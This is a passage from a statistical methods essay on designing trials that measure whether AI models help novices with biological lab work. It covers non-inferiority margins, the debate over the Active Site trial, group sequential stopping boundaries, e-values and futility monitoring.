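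Other statisticians defend some power calculations made after the data are in. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites a warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues (2024) against extending the criticism of observed power to all such calculations. Hong and colleagues, for example, recalculated the power of the Active Site trial using the control arm's observed success rate but not the observed effect. Their figures show why the trial was likely to end in a null result and can be used to plan a larger trial. A reader still needs the interval to learn which effects the trial's data rule out.

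### Making the trial show that uplift is small

An ordinary test assumes that the AI system makes no difference and requires strong evidence to reject that assumption. Hoenig and Heisey note that many scientists would prefer to reverse this burden of proof for questions of product safety and public welfare. The reversed test assumes that uplift is at least as large as a margin Δ, the smallest uplift that would change the decision. Researchers may conclude that uplift is below Δ only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. To check this, they see whether the one-sided 95% upper limit for uplift is below Δ.

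Medicine has two versions of this test. An equivalence test checks whether two treatments differ by less than the margin Δ in either direction. Hoenig and Heisey describe Schuirmann's method, which uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. A non-inferiority test needs only one of those two tests, because it checks whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than the margin. This is the right version for misuse trials, since it does no harm if the AI system hinders people.

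The number of people needed per arm is approximately

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ [Δ − (p₂ − p₁)]²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, α is now the risk of wrongly declaring that uplift is below the margin, and 1 − β is the chance of declaring it when it is true.

| Margin | People per arm if there is no true uplift | People per arm if true uplift is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
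| 20 points | 50 | 96 |
| 15 points | 88 | 215 |
| 10 points | 198 | 860 |

*20% success rate in the control arm, 5% one-sided level, 80% power, normal approximation.*

Ruling out an uplift of 20 points takes fewer people than the 64 per arm needed to detect one, because chance variation is smaller when the success rate is 20% in both arms. Smaller margins require more people, especially if the AI system gives some harmless amount of help. If the true uplift is 5 points, a trial with a 10-point margin needs 860 people per arm, because the true uplift is only 5 points below the margin.

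The main advantage of the reversed test is that a trial that is too small will usually be inconclusive, whereas under the ordinary test it would usually produce a null result that looks like good news. With a 10-point margin, 64 people per arm and a 50% prior that uplift is exactly 10 points rather than zero, an ordinary null result leaves a 40% probability of 10-point uplift. Passing the reversed test lowers that probability to about 11%. The drawback is that a system that gives no uplift would pass only about 41% of the time. The rest of the time, the team would learn that its trial was too small to settle the question.

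Hoenig and Heisey point out a related flaw in the common practice of declaring two groups equivalent when the difference is non-significant and the planned power was adequate. The larger the trial, the smaller the observed difference must be to count as reassuring. In the imagined trial, a gap of 12.5 points could be non-significant with 64 people per arm, while a gap of about 4 points would be significant with 640. With the reversed test, a larger trial instead makes it easier to show that a system is useless when it is.

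Researchers can apply both tests to the same data, and the results need not conflict. If 125 of 500 people succeed with AI and 100 of 500 without it, the uplift is significant (P = 0.03), but its upper limit is 9.3 points. The AI system probably helps, but by less than a 10-point margin. A trial can also support neither conclusion, as when the imagined trial has 18 successes against 13 and the margin is 20 points.

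#### Choosing the margin

In drug trials, the margin for a non-inferiority test is usually a fraction of the benefit the older treatment has already shown. Misuse trials have no such benchmark, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. A team can instead set the margin by deciding what increase in risk would justify stricter safeguards, then estimating what trial result would correspond to that increase.

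One survey offers rough numbers for the second step. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm completed the core tasks, the median forecast for the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Someone who would tolerate anything short of a doubled outbreak risk could use this to justify a margin a little below 20 percentage points. That justification would be fragile, because forecasters disagreed widely about the baseline risk (the middle half of their original answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%) and nobody can check the link between laboratory success and outbreaks.

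The size of the trial should not determine the margin. A team that can recruit only 64 people per arm may prefer 20 points to 10 because it has enough people to test for 20, but it would then be prepared to accept an increase from 20% to 39%. The choice can matter a great deal, as in a medical trial that Altman and Bland (2004) criticised in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*. The researchers had concluded that removing children's adenoids was ineffective at preventing ear infections. They had set out to find a 25% reduction, and their interval still allowed an absolute reduction of 18%, which some parents might have thought worth having.

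Teams should also register the margin before the trial. Afterwards, it is too easy to find reasons for one just above the upper limit.

#### Ratios and differences

A margin can be a difference or a ratio, and at low success rates the two can lead to opposite conclusions. In the Active Site trial, the upper limits of the 95% intervals were 6.9 points for the difference and 2.62 for the risk ratio. The trial's data, which included nine successes, could therefore rule out a 10-point increase but not a doubling of the success rate. At a success rate of 6.6% in both arms, ruling out a 10-point increase requires roughly 77 people per arm, while ruling out a doubling requires about 365.

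This happens because a 10-point increase is a very large effect when few people succeed without AI. If only 2% do, a system that raised the rate to 11% would multiply it by more than five, but the 9-point increase would still fall below a 10-point margin.

Whether the difference or the ratio is the better measure depends on how the trial relates to real misuse. The difference is the number of extra people per hundred who would succeed under the trial's conditions, which are often easier than real ones. Hong and colleagues, for example, gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials. If only one person in ten could get a laboratory and materials alone, and AI did not help with that, the real difference would be a tenth of the trial's, but the ratio would be the same. The ratio is therefore easier to apply to other conditions, provided that AI helps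 only with the steps in the trial. But it can make a trivial change look large, such as an increase from one success in 10,000 to three. Where success is rare, a careful team would set a margin for each measure and claim that uplift is small only if both upper limits are below their margins.

### The dispute over the Active Site result

Righetti, who helped run the trial, thinks its null result rightly lowered some estimates of risk. In his post for METR, he finds the result very informative because it surprised most of the experts and superforecasters and provided a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

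The survey by Parry and colleagues supports the claim that the trial's result was surprising. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest with 8% and 16%. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. When 65 of the original 77 forecasters answered again three months later, 26 had lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

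Critics are right that the comparison between the arms had too little power to justify much reassurance, and Hong and colleagues also describe the trial as underpowered. It had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so a non-significant result alone would lower a 50% prior probability of a doubling only to 40%. The counts are more informative, because the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm. Given nine successes, the probability that exactly four fall in the AI arm is 25% if AI makes no difference, 10.5% if it doubles the odds of success and 4.1% if it triples them. If no effect and a doubling were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a doubling is now 30%. The same calculation for a tripling gives 14%. It is reasonable to lower one's estimate of AI's effect on this evidence, but not to dismiss a doubling.

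Low power matters much less for the absolute success rates. An approximate 95% interval for the AI arm is 2% to 13%, well below the 27% that forecasters expected. For the control arm it is 3% to 14%, which excludes the virologists' 30%. So the trial gave good evidence that few novices could complete this work in eight weeks, with or without the AI models of the time. That is a large part of what Righetti finds reassuring, and it doesn't depend on a precise estimate of uplift.

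If Active Site had recruited thousands of novices and found a risk ratio of almost exactly 1, that would have answered the objection about power, but the objections about whom and what the trial tested would remain.

The participants were novices, and Hong and colleagues suggest that trained people may gain more from the same model, and sooner, because they can judge its suggestions and ask better questions. If so, a policy of waiting for novices to succeed could miss an earlier danger. But novices vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even a low success rate among them could matter. Righetti accepts that the trial tested only one threat model and wants pilots of expert trials to begin now, though he expects expert trials to be much harder to run. He also thinks the result is informative about other threats, because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. That is a reasonable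 guess about the models, but it doesn't show that experts and novices benefit equally.

The participants may also have used the AI badly. Two in five of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped the models find a problem. Hong and colleagues respond that people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, which they take as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success. But this is also a null result, and the odds ratio of 1.39 had a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could have been associated with much better results. People also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

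Another objection is the age of the models, and there is now direct evidence for it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the AI arm's transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the molecular cloning task. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 before assembling them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

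The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had started with the right pieces. This suggests that bad advice from the models held the AI arm back, as well as a lack of manual skill. The other participants might have done worse than 41% even with the right pieces, because those who chose correctly were probably more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions. Better advice at one step doesn't guarantee that more people would finish all three tasks, but it makes the 2025 result less reassuring about a 2026 model.

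## Planned interim looks and the boundaries for stopping early

A trial that enrolls people over several weeks produces results gradually. Researchers may see well before the end that the AI arm is doing better, and in a misuse trial they would want to act on that quickly. They can plan an interim look, which is an analysis partway through after which the trial may stop. But if they apply the ordinary significance test at every look, they will too often report uplift from AI systems that provide none.

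### Why repeated looks produce false positives

Suppose 1,000 teams each run the trial with 64 people per arm on an AI system that makes no difference. Each team applies a one-sided 5% test when 32 people per arm have finished and again when all 64 have. About 50 teams get a significant result at the first look and about 50 at the second. Roughly 20 teams are in both groups, because the second analysis includes the data from the first. That leaves about 80 teams, or 8%, with at least one false positive.

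A two-sided 5% test has a false-positive rate of about 8% with two looks. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* quotes 1969 results from Armitage and colleagues for more looks: 14.2% after five equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. The rate keeps rising, though more slowly than it would for separate experiments, because each look mostly re-examines old data. Few doctors saw these calculations at first. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, the earlier papers were heavily mathematical, and McPherson's two-page article was the first to put the inflated rates into one simple table.

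Repeated looks also raise the error rate of the reversed test, which checks whether uplift is below a margin. If a team runs that test twice at the 5% level and stops as soon as it passes, the risk of false reassurance is also about 8% when uplift is exactly at the margin.

### A design with one planned look

A group sequential design fixes this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Before the trial, the researchers choose the maximum number of participants, the number of looks and a boundary for each look. The simplest version of the imagined trial has one interim look at 32 people per arm and a final analysis at 64.

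The researchers first calculate the information fraction, t, the share of the trial's final information they have at the look. Information is the inverse of the variance of the estimated uplift. With two equal arms, it grows in proportion to the number of people, so t is 32 ÷ 64, or 0.5.

They then calculate the test statistic from all the data so far:

Z = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) ÷ √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/n]

where p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the observed success rates in the control and AI arms, p̄ is the rate in both arms together and n is the number of people per arm. If Z reaches the boundary, they stop and conclude that there is uplift. Otherwise they continue to the next look, or end the trial without a significant result if this was the last one.

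Suppose 14 of the first 32 people with AI have succeeded and 6 of the first 32 without it. The difference is 25 percentage points and the combined success rate is 31%, so Z is 0.25 ÷ 0.116, or 2.16. That is above 1.645, the threshold for an ordinary one-sided test, but whether the team can stop depends on which boundary it chose.

Pocock's boundary is the same number at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary starts high and falls:

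Pocock: stop if Z ≥ c

O'Brien–Fleming: stop if Z ≥ c ÷ √t

For each boundary, statisticians choose c so that a trial with no uplift has a 5% chance of crossing at one or more looks. They calculate c from the joint distribution of the test statistics, which are correlated because each look includes the data from earlier looks. For a one-sided test with looks at half and all of the data, the correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71, and c is 1.875 for Pocock and 1.678 for O'Brien–Fleming.

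At the halfway look, the trial stops under the Pocock boundary of 1.875 but continues under the O'Brien–Fleming boundary of 1.678 ÷ √0.5, or 2.37. One more success in the AI arm would have raised Z to 2.40, enough to stop under either rule.

The gap between the two boundaries is wider with more looks:

| Share of data | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.12 | 3.92 |
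| 40% | 2.12 | 2.77 |
| 60% | 2.12 | 2.26 |
| 80% | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| 100% | 2.12 | 1.75 |

*Five equally spaced looks, one-sided 5% level overall.*

A small trial is very unlikely to stop at the first O'Brien–Fleming look. With 13 people per arm and no successes in the control arm, at least ten people in the AI arm would have to succeed for the result to cross the boundary.

*Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives two arguments against a constant threshold. First, a constant threshold makes early stopping fairly easy, which some statisticians consider undesirable and unconvincing. Second, it can make the final result awkward to interpret. If the imagined trial finishes with 22 successes against 13, the P value is 0.037, which would be significant without interim looks but misses the Pocock boundary of 0.030. The same result is significant under O'Brien–Fleming, where the final threshold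 is 0.047.

Early looks also cost power, which the team can restore by raising the maximum number of participants.

| Design | Maximum per arm | Average per arm if success rises from 20% to 40% | Average per arm if AI makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim look | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, one look halfway | 65 | 56 | 65 |
| Pocock, one look halfway | 72 | 54 | 71 |

*One-sided 5% level, 80% power, normal approximation.*

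The Pocock design needs ten fewer people per arm on average if the AI system really doubles the success rate, but up to eight more if the trial runs to the end. If the team cannot go above 64, the Pocock design has about 76% power and the O'Brien–Fleming design about 79%. Neither design reduces the sample size much when the AI system makes no difference, because these boundaries only allow a trial to stop for uplift, and stopping for lack of effect needs a separate rule.

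Drug researchers generally prefer boundaries that are hard to cross early, since an early stop can put a new treatment on the market with less evidence about its safety. In a misuse trial, an early stop for uplift usually leads to tighter safeguards, which the developer can relax if later evidence is reassuring. That is a reason to accept Pocock's easier early boundary if the team can afford the extra participants it requires.

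### Looks at unplanned times

Both boundaries assume that the team knows when each look will happen. In practice, participants drop out or take longer than expected, and on the planned date 40 people per arm may have finished where the design called for 32. Lan and DeMets solved this problem with an error-spending function, α(t), which gives the total false-positive risk that the trial may have used up by the time it has a share t of its data. Two common choices for a one-sided test resemble the older boundaries:

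Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z₁₋α/₂ ÷ √t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z₁₋α/₂ is 1.96 for α = 5%. Both functions start at zero and reach the full 5% at the end of the trial.

| Share of data at the first look | Pocock type: risk spent | Boundary | O'Brien–Fleming type: risk spent | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 2.10 | 0.009% | 3.75 |
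| 50% | 3.1% | 1.87 | 0.6% | 2.54 |
| 62.5% | 3.6% | 1.79 | 1.3% | 2.22 |
| 75% | 4.1% | 1.73 | 2.4% | 1.98 |

The first boundary is the value that Z exceeds with probability α(t) when there is no uplift. For the second look, the team subtracts the probability it has already spent. An O'Brien–Fleming type look at the halfway point spends 0.56 of the 5 percentage points, leaving 4.44. The team then sets the final boundary so that, with no uplift, the probability of first crossing at the end is 4.44%. This gives a boundary of 1.66, barely above the 1.645 of an ordinary test.

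The halfway boundary of 2.54 is stricter than the original 2.37 because the function only approximates O'Brien and Fleming's rule. But the function lets the team look at 40 people per arm instead, where t is 0.625 and the valid boundary is 2.22. The timing must not depend on the results. If researchers bring a look forward because the AI arm seems to be ahead, they are choosing to look when a false positive is most likely, and the 5% guarantee no longer holds.

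### What to fix before the trial

*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2025) is a draft guideline on trials that change in response to their own data. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. Uplift trials fall outside its scope, but its list of decisions to make in advance suits them well. Before the trial starts, researchers should specify the number and timing of the looks, the stopping rule, the statistical methods for the interim and final analyses, and how they will keep interim results confidential. They should also compare the design with simpler alternatives on power, expected sample size and the reliability of the resulting decisions.

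A registered plan for the imagined trial could be short. It might specify one look after 32 people per arm have an outcome, a Pocock-type spending function with a total risk of 5%, the formula for Z, and a method for correcting the estimate if the trial stops. It should also say how to count anyone who drops out before the look. If the interim analysis excludes dropouts but the final analysis counts them as failures, the two statistics measure different things and the calculated boundaries no longer apply.

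People in an uplift trial know whether they have an AI system, and the FDA draft considers secrecy about the overall results especially important in trials of this kind. Staff who learn that the AI arm is behind may recruit less eagerly or encourage participants differently, and nobody can correct for such changes afterwards. The draft therefore recommends that an independent committee review the interim results and advise whether to stop the trial. If a developer were testing its own model, neither the product team nor the laboratory staff would see the comparison between the arms.

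Even a decision to continue reveals something about the interim results. Anyone who knows the Pocock rule and sees the imagined trial continue past its look can infer that, except in unusual cases, the AI arm was not ahead by eight or more successes. Researchers can reduce this leak by keeping the exact boundary in a document that only the committee and its statistician have.

Drug companies and European industry groups have complained that the guideline seems to require more justification for an adaptive design than for a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Their complaint is fair for the simplest designs, since a single interim look with a proper boundary adds little uncertainty, as the draft acknowledges. The Japanese regulator PMDA (2026) still listed E20 among the unfinished guidelines on 30 July 2026, and ICH's next assembly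 is on 17 and 18 November 2026 (Swissmedic, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*).

### Exact boundaries for small counts

The boundaries so far assume that Z follows a normal distribution. This works well with 32 people per arm and a true success rate of 20% in both. The Pocock boundary should give a false positive at the halfway look 3.0% of the time, and summing the binomial probabilities of all the outcomes that cross it gives 3.1%.

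At a true success rate of 5%, the same calculation gives only 1.6%. With so few successes, Z can take only a few values, and the first one past the boundary may be far beyond it. The trial then uses less of its permitted error than planned and loses power.

The approximation can also make an individual result look much stronger than an exact test does. If four people succeed with AI and nobody does without it, Z is 2.07, which crosses the Pocock boundary and corresponds to a P value of 0.019. Fisher's exact test gives 0.057, the probability that chance alone would put all four successes in the AI arm, given that there were four in total.

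The remedy is to calculate the boundary from the binomial distribution itself. With 32 people per arm at the halfway look, each arm can have from 0 to 32 successes, so there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible outcomes. The statistician marks the outcomes that would stop the trial and calculates the probability of each under a common success rate p:

P(x₁, x₂) = C(32, x₁) C(32, x₂) p^(x₁ + x₂) (1 − p)^(64 − x₁ − x₂)

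where x₁ and x₂ are the successes in the two arms and C(32, x) is the number of ways to choose x people from 32. For each outcome that lets the trial continue, the statistician adds every possible result from the second half and marks those that would end in a significant result. The total probability of all the marked paths is the false-positive rate for that p. Nobody knows the true rate, so the statistician repeats the sum for values of p between 0 and 1 and adjusts the boundary until even the worst case is at most 5%. A computer does all of this in seconds.

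An exact boundary keeps the planned error rate, but a trial with few successes still has little power. Suppose a trial the size of Active Site's had an interim look at 38 people per arm. At the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, two or three people without AI would have finished the core tasks by then, if outcomes arrived evenly. If two had finished, nine people with AI would need to finish for Fisher's test to give a P value below Pocock's threshold of 0.030. Eight would give 0.043. The interim look could detect only a very large effect, so a team that expects few people to finish would do better to choose an endpoint that more people reach.

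### Estimates after an early stop

A trial is more likely to stop early when chance has exaggerated the difference between the arms. If the AI system raises success from 20% to 40%, the imagined trial crosses the Pocock boundary at the halfway look about 45% of the time. In those trials the observed difference averages 30 percentage points, although the true difference is 20. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary stops fewer trials at that look, 27%, but the observed difference in them averages about 34 points.

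The trials that continue err the other way. Under Pocock they end with an average difference of 16 points, because the luckiest ones have already stopped. Across all trials the average is 22 points. For a single look halfway through, the average overestimate is approximately

½ × s × φ((b − δ)/s)

where s is the standard error of the difference at the look, b is the difference needed to stop, δ is the true difference and φ is the height of the normal curve. In the example s is 0.112 and b is about 0.215, which gives 2.2 points.

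One correction uses this formula in reverse to find the true difference for which the design would, on average, produce the observed estimate. For the result of 14 successes against 6, it lowers the estimate from 25 points to about 23. The confidence interval needs adjusting too. An ordinary one-sided 95% lower limit for that result is about 7 points, and replacing 1.645 with the Pocock value of 1.875 lowers it to 4. Under the FDA draft, researchers should choose methods like these before the trial.

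The correction is modest because it averages over all trials, whether or not they stopped early, so it doesn't remove the exaggeration among those that did. If AI has no effect and one person in five succeeds either way, about 3% of trials still cross the Pocock boundary at the halfway look, and the observed difference in those trials averages 22 points. So a reader who knows only that a trial stopped early with a gap of 25 points should be fairly confident that there is some uplift but much less confident about its size. The size matters when a decision depends on a margin. It also matters when a later team uses the estimate to plan its own trial, because an exaggerated effect leads to a sample that is too small.

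### When a look saves people or time

How much recruitment an early stop saves depends on the length of the task and the pace at which people join. Suppose a trial recruits r people per arm each week and each person's outcome takes d weeks. When n₁ people per arm have finished, another r × d are still working. If the maximum is N, stopping then saves

N − n₁ − r × d

people per arm, or none if that figure is negative. With four recruits per arm a week, a maximum of 64 and a look at 32, the savings are:

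| Time to outcome | Still working at the look, per arm | Not yet recruited, per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 31 |
| 1 week | 4 | 28 |
| 4 weeks | 16 | 16 |
| 8 weeks | 32 | 0 |

These savings apply only if the trial stops early. With a one-week task and a 45% chance of stopping, the average saving is about 13 people per arm. The FDA draft warns more generally that an adaptive design may not help if people enrol quickly compared with the time it takes to assess them.

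Benchmark tests of AI models are well suited to early stopping because each answer is available almost at once and skipped questions use no computing. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) apply Pocock's method to models that answer benchmark questions in batches of 100. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points either way cut the computing cost by 80%. Uplift trials come closest to these conditions when the tasks are short and done on a computer. The method also assumes that observations are independent, which is easier to defend for separate questions than for people who share a laboratory and pick up one another's habits.

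A team with a long task can reduce the number of people it needs by recruiting in waves. It might run 32 people per arm through the task, analyse the results, and recruit another 32 per arm only if necessary. Stopping after the first wave saves 64 people in total, but running both waves takes longer than a single batch. An eight-week task takes eight weeks in a single batch and sixteen in two waves, or about twelve on average with a 45% chance of stopping after the first wave. Waves make sense when people or laboratory places are scarce, and a single batch is better when the deadline is the main constraint and the laboratory has room for everyone.

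Running the trial in waves also gives the provider more time to change the model. If the second wave uses a newer version, the final statistic combines the effects of two AI systems. The team can hold the version fixed or treat the second wave as a new trial.

#### Outcomes that arrive after the decision

When a trial stops recruiting, some participants may still be working on the task, and their results can weaken the finding that led the team to stop. Suppose the imagined trial stops recruiting at 14 successes against 6, with another 8 people per arm still working. If 2 of the 8 succeed in each arm, the totals become 16 and 8 out of 40, and Z falls from 2.16 to 1.95. If instead 1 succeeds with AI and 3 without, the totals are 15 and 9, and Z falls to 1.46.

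In designs for delayed outcomes, the team decides at the interim look only whether to stop recruiting. It then waits for the outcomes of everyone who has started and applies a second threshold to the complete data before concluding anything about uplift. A simple version requires the result to cross the Pocock boundary at the look and to stay above, say, 1.645 when the last outcomes arrive. The extra condition can only reduce false positives, so the overall rate stays at or below 5%, though the design loses some power. More elaborate versions choose both thresholds together and lose less power. With either version, the team should report the results both at the look and with all the data, as the FDA draft also recommends.

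In a misuse trial, the team can tighten safeguards as soon as the boundary is crossed and reconsider them when the final outcomes are in.

Another way to handle slow outcomes is to base the interim look on an early milestone, but this works only if the milestone predicts completion. In the Active Site trial, a team that relied on the early steps might have announced an uplift that the main endpoint did not support. It is safer to use a milestone to decide when to stop recruiting than to base the trial's conclusion on it.

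### Tests that are valid at every moment

Group sequential designs need a maximum size, but the "continuous" trial that Righetti suggested, which keeps recruiting as new models appear, has none. It cannot use a constant threshold such as Pocock's, because Z will eventually cross any fixed value by chance if the trial runs long enough. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) makes this point about online experiments with no set length. It proposes requiring significance repeatedly and shows that the requirement cannot stay constant in an unlimited test, though it can come arbitrarily close to constant.

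Abraham Wald developed the earliest widely used solution, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. It compares how well two specific hypotheses predict the data. In the imagined trial, the team could recruit people in pairs and randomly give one of each pair the AI system. Only pairs in which exactly one person succeeds provide information about the difference between the arms. If AI is useless, that person is equally likely to be in either arm. If the success rates are 20% without AI and 40% with it, only the control participant succeeds in 12% of all pairs and only the AI participant succeeds in 32%, so the AI participant is the successful one in 73% of the pairs with exactly one success.

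The team starts with a ratio of 1. Each pair in which only the AI participant succeeds multiplies it by 0.727 ÷ 0.5, or 1.45, and each pair in which only the control participant succeeds multiplies it by 0.273 ÷ 0.5, or 0.55. Under Wald's rule, the team stops and concludes that there is uplift when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, and stops without that conclusion when it falls to β/(1 − α). For a false-positive rate (α) of 5% and power (1 − β) of 80%, these limits are 16 and 0.21.

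On average this trial needs a little over 40 people per arm, whether the AI system doubles the success rate or does nothing. The fixed design needs 64, about half as many again, although an unlucky sequential trial can go well past that number. The saving depends on knowing each pair's outcome before recruiting the next, which is much more practical for a two-hour computer task than for eight weeks in a laboratory. The stated power applies only to a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. If the uplift is smaller, the trial is more likely to end at the lower limit.

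#### E-values

Wald's ratio is an example of an e-value, a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if there is no uplift. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the AI arm at fair odds. If the AI system gives no uplift, the gambler cannot expect to make a profit, and the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α (Ville's inequality). A team that claims uplift only when the ratio is 20 or more therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false positive, however often it looks and whenever it stops.

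Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, show that the same guarantee covers any Bayes factor whose prior is a proper probability distribution. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, averaging over the possible effect sizes under each. The guarantee does not cover stopping when a posterior probability passes a threshold.

Allowing unlimited looks makes the test less sensitive. If both people succeeded in three pairs, the halfway result of 14 successes against 6 leaves 11 pairs in which only the AI participant succeeded and 3 in which only the control participant did. The e-value is then 1.4545¹¹ × 0.5455³, or about 10, which is half the threshold of 20, although the same result crossed the Pocock boundary. Even the final result the planners hoped for, 26 successes against 13, gives an e-value of only about 20.5 if both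 people succeeded in five pairs.

If the AI system doubles the success rate and the trial has to end at 64 people per arm, the e-value reaches 20 only about 60% of the time. For 80% power, the team would need a maximum of about 96 people per arm, though the average would be around 60. A team that can look only once or twice should use a group sequential design, because the e-value would lose power by allowing for looks the team will never take.

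#### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to the size of the uplift. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable only at one planned analysis. With a confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval the team calculates during the trial contains the true value. One version follows from the Bayes factor that Schultzberg and Frånberg give for normally distributed data:

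δ̂ ± (σ/√N) × √[ ((1 + r)/r) × (2 ln(1/α) + ln(1 + r)) ]

Here δ̂ is the observed difference, σ is the standard deviation of one person's outcome, N is half the number of people per arm, and r = NV²/σ². The team sets V in advance to roughly the effect size it expects, and the intervals are narrowest relative to the data when that guess is about right.

With 64 people per arm, an average success rate of 30% and V set to 20 points, the confidence sequence gives an interval of the observed difference plus or minus 25 points, compared with plus or minus 16 for an ordinary two-sided interval. The extra width makes it much harder for a team to show that uplift is below a margin. Even if both arms had the same number of successes, the interval would still include an uplift of 25 points, which is larger than the 20-point increase (from 20% to 40%) that the trial was designed to detect.

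E-values suit a series of small trials because a team can multiply them across trials. If a first trial ends with an e-value of 5 and a second trial with new participants ends with 4, the combined e-value is 20. The 5% guarantee still holds even if the team ran the second trial only because the first looked promising. If the two trials used different models, though, the combined result shows only that at least one of the models gave uplift, not which one.

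## Stopping early because no uplift is appearing

Futility stopping means ending a trial early because a significant result has become unlikely. In a drug trial this is usually the cautious choice, because development of the new drug stops, patients keep the existing treatment, and a mistake means that nobody gets a useful drug. In an uplift trial, the developer may be waiting to release the model and can easily misread "stopped for futility" as a finding that the model is safe.

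*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) separates two very different situations that are both called futility. In a trial of drugs against blood clots in COVID-19 outpatients, only five of 558 patients had any of the events that the researchers were counting, so the trial could no longer answer its question and was stopped. A trial of an HIV vaccine in more than 5,400 people did answer its question, finding that the vaccine's efficacy was only 6%. An uplift trial that few people finish resembles the COVID-19 trial, but a press release could give the impression that it had found little effect, as the HIV trial did.

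### Three forecasts from one interim result

Suppose that at the imagined trial's interim look, with 32 people per arm, 6 people have succeeded without AI and 7 with it. The difference is 3 percentage points and the test statistic Z is 0.31. The team now has to decide whether to continue.

Conditional power is the probability that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the true effect. For a one-sided 5% test it is

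CP(θ) = Φ( [Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.645] ÷ √(1 − t) )

where t is the share of the data already in, here 0.5, and θ is the value of Z that the assumed effect would produce on average in a full trial. The term Z√t is what the first half contributes to the final statistic, and θ(1 − t) is what the second half should add.

If the current trend continues, θ is Z ÷ √t, or 0.44, and conditional power is 4%. If AI has the planned effect of raising success from 20% to 40%, θ is 1.645 + 0.842, or 2.49, and conditional power is 40%.

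Predictive probability avoids choosing a single effect. It averages conditional power over the posterior distribution of θ, so that each possible effect counts according to how plausible the interim data leave it. With a flat prior, the average is

PP = Φ( [Z/√t − 1.645] × √[t/(1 − t)] )

which gives 11%.

| Assumption about the true effect | Chance of a significant final result | Question it answers |
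|---|---|---|
| Equal to the 3 points observed so far | 4% | What if the first half measured the effect exactly? |
| Uncertain, with a flat prior | 11% | How likely is success, given only the interim data? |
| Equal to the planned 20 points | 40% | If the effect we fear is real, could we still find it? |

The 4% is calculated as if the estimate from 64 people were the true effect, although the 90% confidence interval runs from −13 to 20 points. Averaging over that uncertainty raises the figure to 11%, because some of the plausible effects are large. The 40% is calculated without using the first half as evidence about the effect. It is the most relevant figure for a team worried about missing real uplift, but it doesn't measure how likely such uplift is.

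A different prior changes the predictive probability. A prior centred on no uplift, with a standard deviation of 8 points, lowers it to 5%, and one equally narrow but centred on 20 points raises it to 26%. (Strictly, these averages are "predictive power". *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting* reserves "predictive probability" for trials whose final test is itself Bayesian. With a flat prior and a normal approximation, the two coincide.)

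Monitoring with predictive probabilities can greatly reduce the number of participants in a large trial. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, describe a cancer trial, CALGB 49907, in which this monitoring ended enrolment at 633 patients out of a maximum of 1,800. But even 633 is five times the size of the imagined uplift trial, and *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes futility analyses as most appropriate for larger, later-phase studies.

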